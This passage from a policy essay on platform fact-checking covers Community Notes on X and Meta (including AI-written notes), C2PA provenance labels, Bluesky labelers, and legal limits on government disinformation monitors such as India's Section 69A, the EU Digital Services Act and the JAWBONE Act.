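X's rules may also discourage dissent. Since September 2022, contributors have earned the right to write notes partly by rating other notes in line with their final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, that those who remained moved closer to the centre, and that controversial topics attracted relatively fewer notes. Other causes are possible, because Elon Musk bought Twitter a few weeks after the rule changed and the programme soon expanded. However, established users' ratings shifted more than newcomers' did, which is consistent with the rule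 changing people's behaviour.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. Tested on past data, this rule would have published 35,945 additional notes that raters judged about as helpful as those that only X published. But notes that both the rule and X published would have appeared only 0.9 hours sooner at the median. Relying on fewer ratings could also make manipulation easier, so the rule requires each note to be strong enough to survive one more hostile rating, though this doesn't guarantee that it would survive several.

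### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began accepting notes written by AI programs. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement, in which people and models write notes but only people rate them.

AI notes do well with raters. In the first seven months, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. But people and AI programs choose different posts to write about. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes on average. Yet X displayed only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes, mainly because the AI usually submitted its notes later and they collected fewer ratings.

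The AI writers are worse at deciding when a post needs a note. When raters marked an AI note as unhelpful, their most common complaint was that the post did not need one. R Street describes a case in which the AI writer correctly identified the origin of a meme character but failed to recognise that the post was a joke.

X's own AI program, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026, according to Miller and colleagues. They also found that AI writers overall had increased the number of notes displayed each day by 86%, and that 42% of posts with displayed notes had only AI-written ones. In May, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, had found that eight AI accounts wrote half of all visible notes. In October, DiResta reported that X itself ran the six that dominated.

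A system designed to avoid a central judge therefore now has a central author, X's Community Writer. X has published the program's code, and the program faces the same limits and human raters as any outside AI writer. But raters can choose only among the notes that somebody proposes. If X's Grok models get a subject wrong, the same mistake or omission may appear under thousands of posts. The program can also delete its own notes after as few as three ratings if they seem likely to fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it could also delete accurate notes on divisive subjects.

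X also controls the scoring code, the ratings data and the space beneath each post. Musk complained in February 2025 that governments and the media were gaming Community Notes, and said he was working to fix it. He can change the threshold or the rules for contributors without asking contributors. Outsiders can't rerun the decision behind an ordinary removal, but X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes, so they can rerun that calculation and may notice such a change.

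### What happened when Meta replaced its fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta said it would replace its paid fact-checking programme in the US with notes. It built the new system on X's published algorithm. Meta can demote a post that a fact-checker rates false, but it does not demote a post for having a note. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes, so it remains the judge of the most serious claims.

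The notes cover different claims from those the professionals chose. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, checked Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X. Meta replied that its programme was young and that it labelled twice as many posts a day as the old US programme had. That is a fair point about volume, but more notes help little if false claims about vaccines go uncorrected.

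The results were similar in the midterms. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote, about a quarter of them about US politics. Some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. Many others gave opinions or unnecessary context. Meta says it publishes about 240 notes a day across three platforms with a very large American audience.

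Outsiders can check much less on Meta's platforms than on X. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, including every note's ratings and history. By November 2026 it was publishing only a page linking to about 40 recent notes. Researchers therefore cannot tell how many accurate notes failed, or whether organised groups voted them down.

The formula may also work badly in some countries. The Oversight Board warned in March 2026 that a single line of disagreement may not capture divisions over religion, ethnicity, language and caste. Suppose a country's government and opposition supporters disagree about taxes but share a prejudice against a small minority. The software would treat their agreement on a note hostile to that minority as a sign of quality. The Board advised Meta to leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks at first,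 and those in crisis or prolonged conflict. In September Meta announced an expansion to 16 Latin American countries.

### Labels that record where a file came from

Another method doesn't require anyone to judge claims. Under a standard called C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record to a photo or video. The record contains a code calculated from the file, so the code no longer matches if somebody alters the file. A viewer's software checks whether the code matches and then whether the signature comes from a maker on a trusted list. The record can also label the file as AI-generated.

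A digital signature lowers the risk that people will believe a fabricated recording or dismiss a genuine one as fake. It works immediately, and organised raters cannot vote it down. But it does not verify the claim that accompanies a picture. For example, an authentic photo of brown tap water could come from a different town than the one named in the caption.

The record also may not reach viewers, because screenshots don't include it and platforms often remove it. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

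Signing images still leaves central power with whoever controls the list of trusted signers and with the platforms that choose what to display. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authentication service and cancelled its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could sign an image it had not taken. Somebody has to be able to cancel certificates, but the same power could be used to exclude a camera maker for worse reasons. If platforms began to distrust unsigned files, a witness who filmed police with an old phone would find it harder to be believed.

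### Filters that users choose

On Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million accounts in late 2025, anyone can run a service that labels posts. Users choose which services to follow and whether a label hides a post, adds a warning or does nothing. For example, a user could subscribe to labels from her local newspaper and ignore those from her local council.

Letting users choose which labelling services to subscribe to lowers the risk that one mistaken or self-interested judgement will hide a true post from everyone. If a group of organised raters takes over a service, its subscribers can leave. Operators can also publish labels as soon as they are ready, because opposing sides do not have to agree first. But the method has less reach, because people who want to believe a false claim are unlikely to subscribe to a service that corrects it, and most people never change their settings.

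The company that sets the defaults therefore keeps a lot of influence. In Bluesky's official app, users cannot switch off the company's own moderation service. In April 2025 Bluesky hid dozens of accounts from users in Turkey at the government's request. People could still see the accounts through some independent apps that connect to the same network, so the censorship was easier to escape than on an ordinary platform, but only for users who knew those apps existed.

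### A shared observatory

Notes and filters deal with individual posts, so they do little to expose who is behind a coordinated campaign. In January 2026 Daniel Schroeder, whose work on AI swarms appears earlier, and many colleagues proposed an AI Influence Observatory in the journal *Science*. Researchers, civil society groups and other institutions would pool their evidence about AI-driven influence operations and agree on common standards for it. Schroeder and his colleagues had called for a UN-backed body in an earlier draft, but favoured a distributed network in the published version.

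The observatory would lower the risk that a government or platform alone decides what counts as an operation. A minister could not easily present a residents' campaign as foreign interference if independent groups held the same evidence and disagreed. Organised raters would also have little influence, because investigators would compare evidence instead of counting votes.

However, it would be slower than a platform's own security team and could not suspend accounts. Its findings would reach the public only if journalists, platforms or governments chose to act on them. Its independence would depend on who paid for it and who could join. The American grant cancellations and visa bans of 2025 show how a government can pressure such groups without addressing their evidence.

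Platforms would still control their private login data, and they can also cut off access to public posts. X ended free access to its data in 2023. In August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers and journalists used to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram.

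## Which limits would restrain a central monitor?

Some governments will want a central monitor as well as correction notes and user-chosen filters. Britain has not yet settled the remit of its planned National Centre for Information Defence, so Parliament could still decide what the centre may look at, what it may keep, who may remove posts on its advice and how much it must disclose.

### Foreign operations only

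A limit on scope would let a monitor look for coordinated deception by foreign states, but not for opinions or citizens' mistakes. It is meant to prevent the mission creep that put British MPs and campaigners in disinformation reports. France wrote such a limit into the decree that created its monitor, VIGINUM. According to hearing records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the decree sets four criteria. An operation must have foreign involvement, and it must spread claims deliberately and on a massive scale by artificial or automated means. The claims must be plainly inaccurate or misleading, and likely to harm the nation's fundamental interests.

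These criteria protect a residents' association that asks its members to copy and paste a complaint, because nobody foreign is involved. They also exclude some real operations. If a foreign state used forty fake accounts to spread an accurate story, the story would not count as inaccurate, though it might still count as misleading.

It is hard to restrict a monitor to foreign accounts because analysts can't tell that an account is foreign until they have examined it. They have to collect citizens' posts to rule those citizens out. Even then, they often fail to identify the sponsor. A speaker at another Assemblée nationale hearing explained that a state can use hacking tools associated with China so that China gets the blame. The EU's diplomatic service left 65% of the incidents it logged in 2025 unattributed, so a monitor that had to name a foreign state before acting could not have acted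 on those incidents.

If the monitor may act on suspicion instead, it will mistake some domestic groups for foreign operations. Suppose analysts examine 100 coordinated groups during an election campaign. Ten are foreign operations and 90 are domestic parties, unions and local campaigns. If the analysts recognise eight of the foreign operations and mistake one in ten of the domestic groups for foreign ones, they will report 17 groups as foreign, including nine that are domestic.

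An official who wants to watch a protest movement therefore needs only a plausible hint of foreign help. One safeguard would be to make analysts write down their evidence of a foreign link when they open a case, then close the case and delete its data if they have found nothing more after 30 days. Some foreign operators would escape by waiting out the 30 days.

### What the monitor may keep

Limits on data would stop analysts from building files on individuals, require them to delete posts early, and bar police and immigration agencies from reusing the material. Without such limits, a system built for one purpose can be used for another. Police in Moscow, for example, used the metro's payment system to detain protesters. VIGINUM lists a second decree, from December 2021, that specifies which personal data it may process, limits how long it may keep the data, and requires deletion.

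Deleting data early makes detection harder, because some operators post normally from fake accounts for months before using them to mislead people. A monitor could keep evidence about accounts it has shown to be fake and delete the rest. Deletion can also destroy evidence that the monitoring was abused. British campaigners learned what officials had collected about them because the files still existed. The monitor should therefore keep a record of what its analysts searched for and who received the results, even after it deletes the posts.

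*Stop the Chill* (2026), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on Congress to bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI to analyse sentiment across whole populations' online speech. Police could still follow a suspect's public posts. Its examples should worry both parties. In 2021 the US Postal Service used AI tools to track right-leaning accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns and 5G. In 2025 ICE sought contractors to monitor "social media sentiment", and the State Department announced that it would use AI to examine student-visa holders' posts.

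The wording would leave gaps. The ban might not cover the State Department's visa staff, one of the group's own examples, because they are not obviously a law enforcement agency. A vendor could also relabel sentiment analysis as "threat detection", or a police force could describe everyone who posted about a march as a suspect. Congress could instead forbid agencies to use such software to choose whom to investigate, whatever the vendor calls it, but outsiders would find it harder to check what officers did with the results.

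### Who may order a removal

An official who can both find a post and have it removed does not have to persuade anyone else that it should come down. Separating the two jobs makes abuse harder, particularly if a court or independent body has to approve removals, but it does not make the monitor independent. The French government's strategy places detection and attribution under the Prime Minister's authority, so the choice of cases by VIGINUM, the French detection agency, still needs outside scrutiny.

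Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act shows how strict safeguards can weaken. It lets the central government block content on grounds such as national security, public order and preventing incitement to crime, but not for falsehood alone. Under the normal procedure, described in Verfassungsblog's *Blocked Without Explanation* (2026), an authorised body submits a request, a designated officer notifies the platform or person hosting the content, and a committee examines the case before the government blocks anything. Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) adds that officials must give written reasons and, if they can identify the user, notify her and let her respond. The Supreme Court relied on these safeguards when it upheld the section in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015).

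Officials can skip the advance notice in an emergency, and Verfassungsblog reports that they do so in most of the cases it discusses, which include political commentary. In April 2026 the government was planning to let more ministries issue emergency orders themselves. In Rediff's *More Ministries May Get Online Content Blocking Powers* (2026), an official said this would be quicker and that ministries' own experts could better judge what was illegal. Both may be true, but the change would also remove the need for agreement from the one ministry that now has to give it.

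The number of blocking orders makes careful review unlikely. Bar and Bench's *Section 69A IT Act and the expanding architecture of digital censorship* puts it at about 6,000 a year between 2018 and October 2023, 12,600 in 2024 and 24,300 in 2025, or nearly 100 per working day in 2025. If the review committee spent ten minutes on each order, it would have to sit for 16 hours a day. Its members also come from the same executive that wants the content blocked.

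Courts have also let the government block more than individual posts. The Karnataka High Court accepted orders to block whole accounts, which also block future posts. In June 2026 the Delhi High Court upheld a temporary block on the messaging service Telegram. According to Jha, in *Social media platforms can be blocked in entirety under Section 69A*, the court reasoned that the "information" the government may block can include an entire platform. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, calls that reading defensible on the statute's text but objects that the judgment supplies no limiting principle. Officials can also avoid Section 69A by sending notices through Sahyog.

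Bar and Bench's article proposes that an emergency order should lapse if the affected person does not get a prompt hearing. At present, an author has to challenge the order to get her post back. Under this rule, officials would have to give her a prompt hearing to keep the post down, which would discourage them from calling every case an emergency.

### Reasons and appeals

An author can't challenge a blocking order she has never seen. India's blocking rules require strict confidentiality, and the government has used them to refuse copies even to the people whose content it blocked. The Delhi High Court made the government give the owner of a blocked satirical website a copy of the order and a hearing, but the Karnataka High Court held that telling the platform was enough. Jha reports in *Delhi High Court seeks Centre's stand on blocking of 'Nehr_Who?' X account* that in September 2026 the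 Delhi court examined another order, against the X account "Nehr_Who?", and asked why the government couldn't share it with the account holder. A challenge to the secrecy and emergency rules is before the Supreme Court.

A user who has a copy of a takedown order can challenge it, as a ruling in October 2026 shows. Police in Haryana had Facebook block a news company's page, saying that a director accused of extortion was using it to intimidate the victim. According to Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*, the Punjab and Haryana High Court cancelled the order because the officer who sent it was too junior. The court also held that users must receive a copy whenever police send such a notice to a platform. Even if the accusation was well founded, the order was invalid, and nobody was likely to notice while it stayed secret.

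India's electronics ministry has since called on platforms to share government notices with the affected users, in a December advisory reported by Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advisory does not cover Section 69A orders. Six days later, an official said these orders concerned national security and that the government had "no intent or reason to reveal" them, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY exempts national security-related content blocks from takedown notice rule* (2026).

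Platforms may not have to follow an advisory, but in August the ministry was considering a rule that would expose them to legal action for ignoring one, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Such a rule would strengthen the advisory on informing users. It could also strengthen an October advisory that urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content during protests (Hindustan Times, *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests*, 2026).

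Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or demotes a post must usually tell the author which rule or law it applied, which facts it relied on, whether it used automation and how to appeal. On all but small platforms, authors have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. They can then go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, although its decisions do not bind the platform. Formal government orders must state their legal basis and reasons, but the Act lets each country decide whether a judge or an official issues them.

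A ministry can still informally point out that a lawful post breaks a platform's own rules, and the platform may remove it under those rules. The Act requires platforms to tell an author who reported a post only where strictly necessary, so the author may never learn that a ministry was involved.

### Public logs and audits

The *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a US Senate bill from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden, would expose informal requests. At least every 120 days, federal agencies would have to report their communications with platforms, broadcasters and AI companies about users' expression. A searchable public website would summarise each communication and list every request for action, "whether implied or express". Senior members of two congressional committees would see the full records.

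The bill would also bar officials from coercing these companies into suppressing lawful speech. Judges could consider an official's tone and power over the company, so angry emails might count as coercion even if none mentioned a penalty. The Missouri decree binds three agencies, whereas the bill would cover agencies including the Executive Office of the President.

The sponsors' summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026), notes that plaintiffs can now win only an injunction, which may be useless once the official has left office. The bill would let them sue for money, even over an unsuccessful attempt to get a post removed, so they would not have to prove that pressure caused a removal. They would still have to show an injury in federal court, which may be difficult if their post stayed up. A narrower House bill, announced in the Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Rep.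 Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (2026), would let citizens sue federal employees who used AI to violate their free-speech rights.

A log's usefulness depends on what officials enter in it. The JAWBONE Act exempts classified information and lawful investigations, so an agency could hide a request by classifying it. Each agency's inspector general would have to check at least every two years whether staff had improperly left out communications. That is sensible, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so they also need protection from dismissal.

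Freedom of information requests are a poor substitute for a log. Surya and Usmani report that a request about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to questions sent to Delhi police.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers access to data. Enforcement can be slow. In December 2025, two years after opening its case against X, the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

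To judge a monitor fairly, auditors need to examine posts it left up as well as posts it removed. A simple random sample would contain too few false posts. If one post in 1,000 is false, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one. Auditors can instead check one in 100 of the posts that the monitor's classifier scored just below the removal threshold and one in 100,000 of the rest. Each missed falsehood they find then counts as 100 or 100,000 in the estimate. They also need posts with very low scores, because a biased classifier may give its worst mistakes the lowest scores.

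### A false report that polling stations have closed

Suppose that on Tuesday morning, two days before the council election, 40 fake accounts report that the polling stations in the east of the town have closed. By 10 a.m., 300 residents who believe the report have repeated it. A monitor without limits could have all 340 posts removed within minutes. The table shows how each limit would change that outcome.

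| Limit | What it delays or blocks | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: coordinated foreign operations only | Analysts can investigate the forty accounts but not the residents; they may not identify a sponsor before the vote | Residents who believed a rumour become suspects |
| Data: no personal files, early deletion | Analysts can't check whether the same residents spread earlier rumours | The council obtains a list of 300 politically active people |
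| Action: a judge must approve removals | The posts stay up until a duty judge rules, say at 1 p.m. | The council removes a true report of a closure |
| Reasons and appeal | Almost nothing, because software can send the notices | A resident outside a locked polling station has no way to correct the judge |
| Public log | Nothing, if officials publish the entry after the vote | The council denies that it asked for the removal |
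| Audit | Nothing before the vote | The monitor quietly ignores rumours that help the council |

The judge causes the longest delay, about three hours. Nobody loses a vote on Tuesday because of it, because the electoral office can publish the correct list of polling stations and platforms can display it above the posts without waiting for a judge. The platform can also suspend the forty accounts for being fake, whoever runs them.

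The same delay would be far more harmful if the posts appeared three hours before voting ended on Thursday. An electoral officer could then order the posts hidden immediately, but they would reappear unless a judge confirmed the order within an hour.

The judge would be most useful when the report an official wants to remove is true. Suppose a burst pipe closes a polling station and staff send voters to the library, but the electoral office has not updated its list. An official who relied on the list would remove accurate directions. A judge could ask someone to phone the polling station. Few disputed claims are that easy to check, so a fast procedure designed for polling stations would be dangerous if officials extended it to claims about unsafe tap water.

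An audit could also find bias in a monitor that never removed a true post. Suppose 100 false posts would keep the council's supporters at home, and another 100 would keep its opponents at home. The monitor removes 90 of the posts aimed at supporters and 30 of those aimed at opponents. All 120 removals are correct, so a check of removed posts would find no errors. The false posts left up would reveal the bias, because 70 target opponents and ten target supporters.

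### Does openness help attackers?

Officials object that disclosure teaches hostile operators how to avoid detection, which is why a British minister refused to say how many posts his team had flagged. This is a reasonable objection to disclosing methods, because an operator who learned from a notice that shared hosting had exposed his accounts would use separate hosts next time.

Telling someone who runs fake accounts that the platform judged them fake adds little, because he already knows which ones he can't log in to. A public log could record who asked for a removal, on what legal ground and with what result, but leave out how analysts found the posts. Sensitive entries could be published months later. Bar and Bench's article suggests that officials who want secrecy should certify in writing what specific harm disclosure would cause, and that a judge should check the claim in private.

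Prior approval by a court is realistic for government orders, but platforms remove too many posts for this, so review of their own decisions has to rely mainly on appeals and audits. If a judge spent half an hour on each of India's 24,300 Section 69A orders in 2025, the work would take 12,150 hours, or a year's work for roughly eight full-time judges. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in six months, and spending even five minutes on each would take almost two million hours.

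Under these limits, a judge will sometimes approve a removal too late, and a monitor that deletes its data will sometimes fail to recognise an operator who returns. Those who want the limits have to accept that some false posts will reach more people as a result.

### The system in an opponent's hands

One way to test whether the limits are strong enough is to imagine a political opponent running the system. The JAWBONE Act's sponsors seem to have reasoned this way. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*, Cruz blames the Biden administration for pressing platforms to silence people. But he had also compared Brendan Carr, the communications regulator under Trump, to a mafioso threatening a bar owner, according to Reason (2026).

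This test can make people too cautious. Hardly anyone would want an opponent to control the police or the tax office without restraint, but most countries need both. People applying the test should therefore imagine an opponent who is bound by the same courts, logs and audits, and who tries to get round them. Refusing to build a monitor may also give less protection than it seems, because an opponent who wins office can rent one, as ICE did.

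The test can also make people too relaxed, because it covers only opponents who might win power. Two large parties that alternate in government may both accept a system that wrongly removes a small religious minority's posts, since neither expects to suffer from it. Members of that minority will never run the monitor, so legislators should ask them too before deciding that its limits are strong enough.
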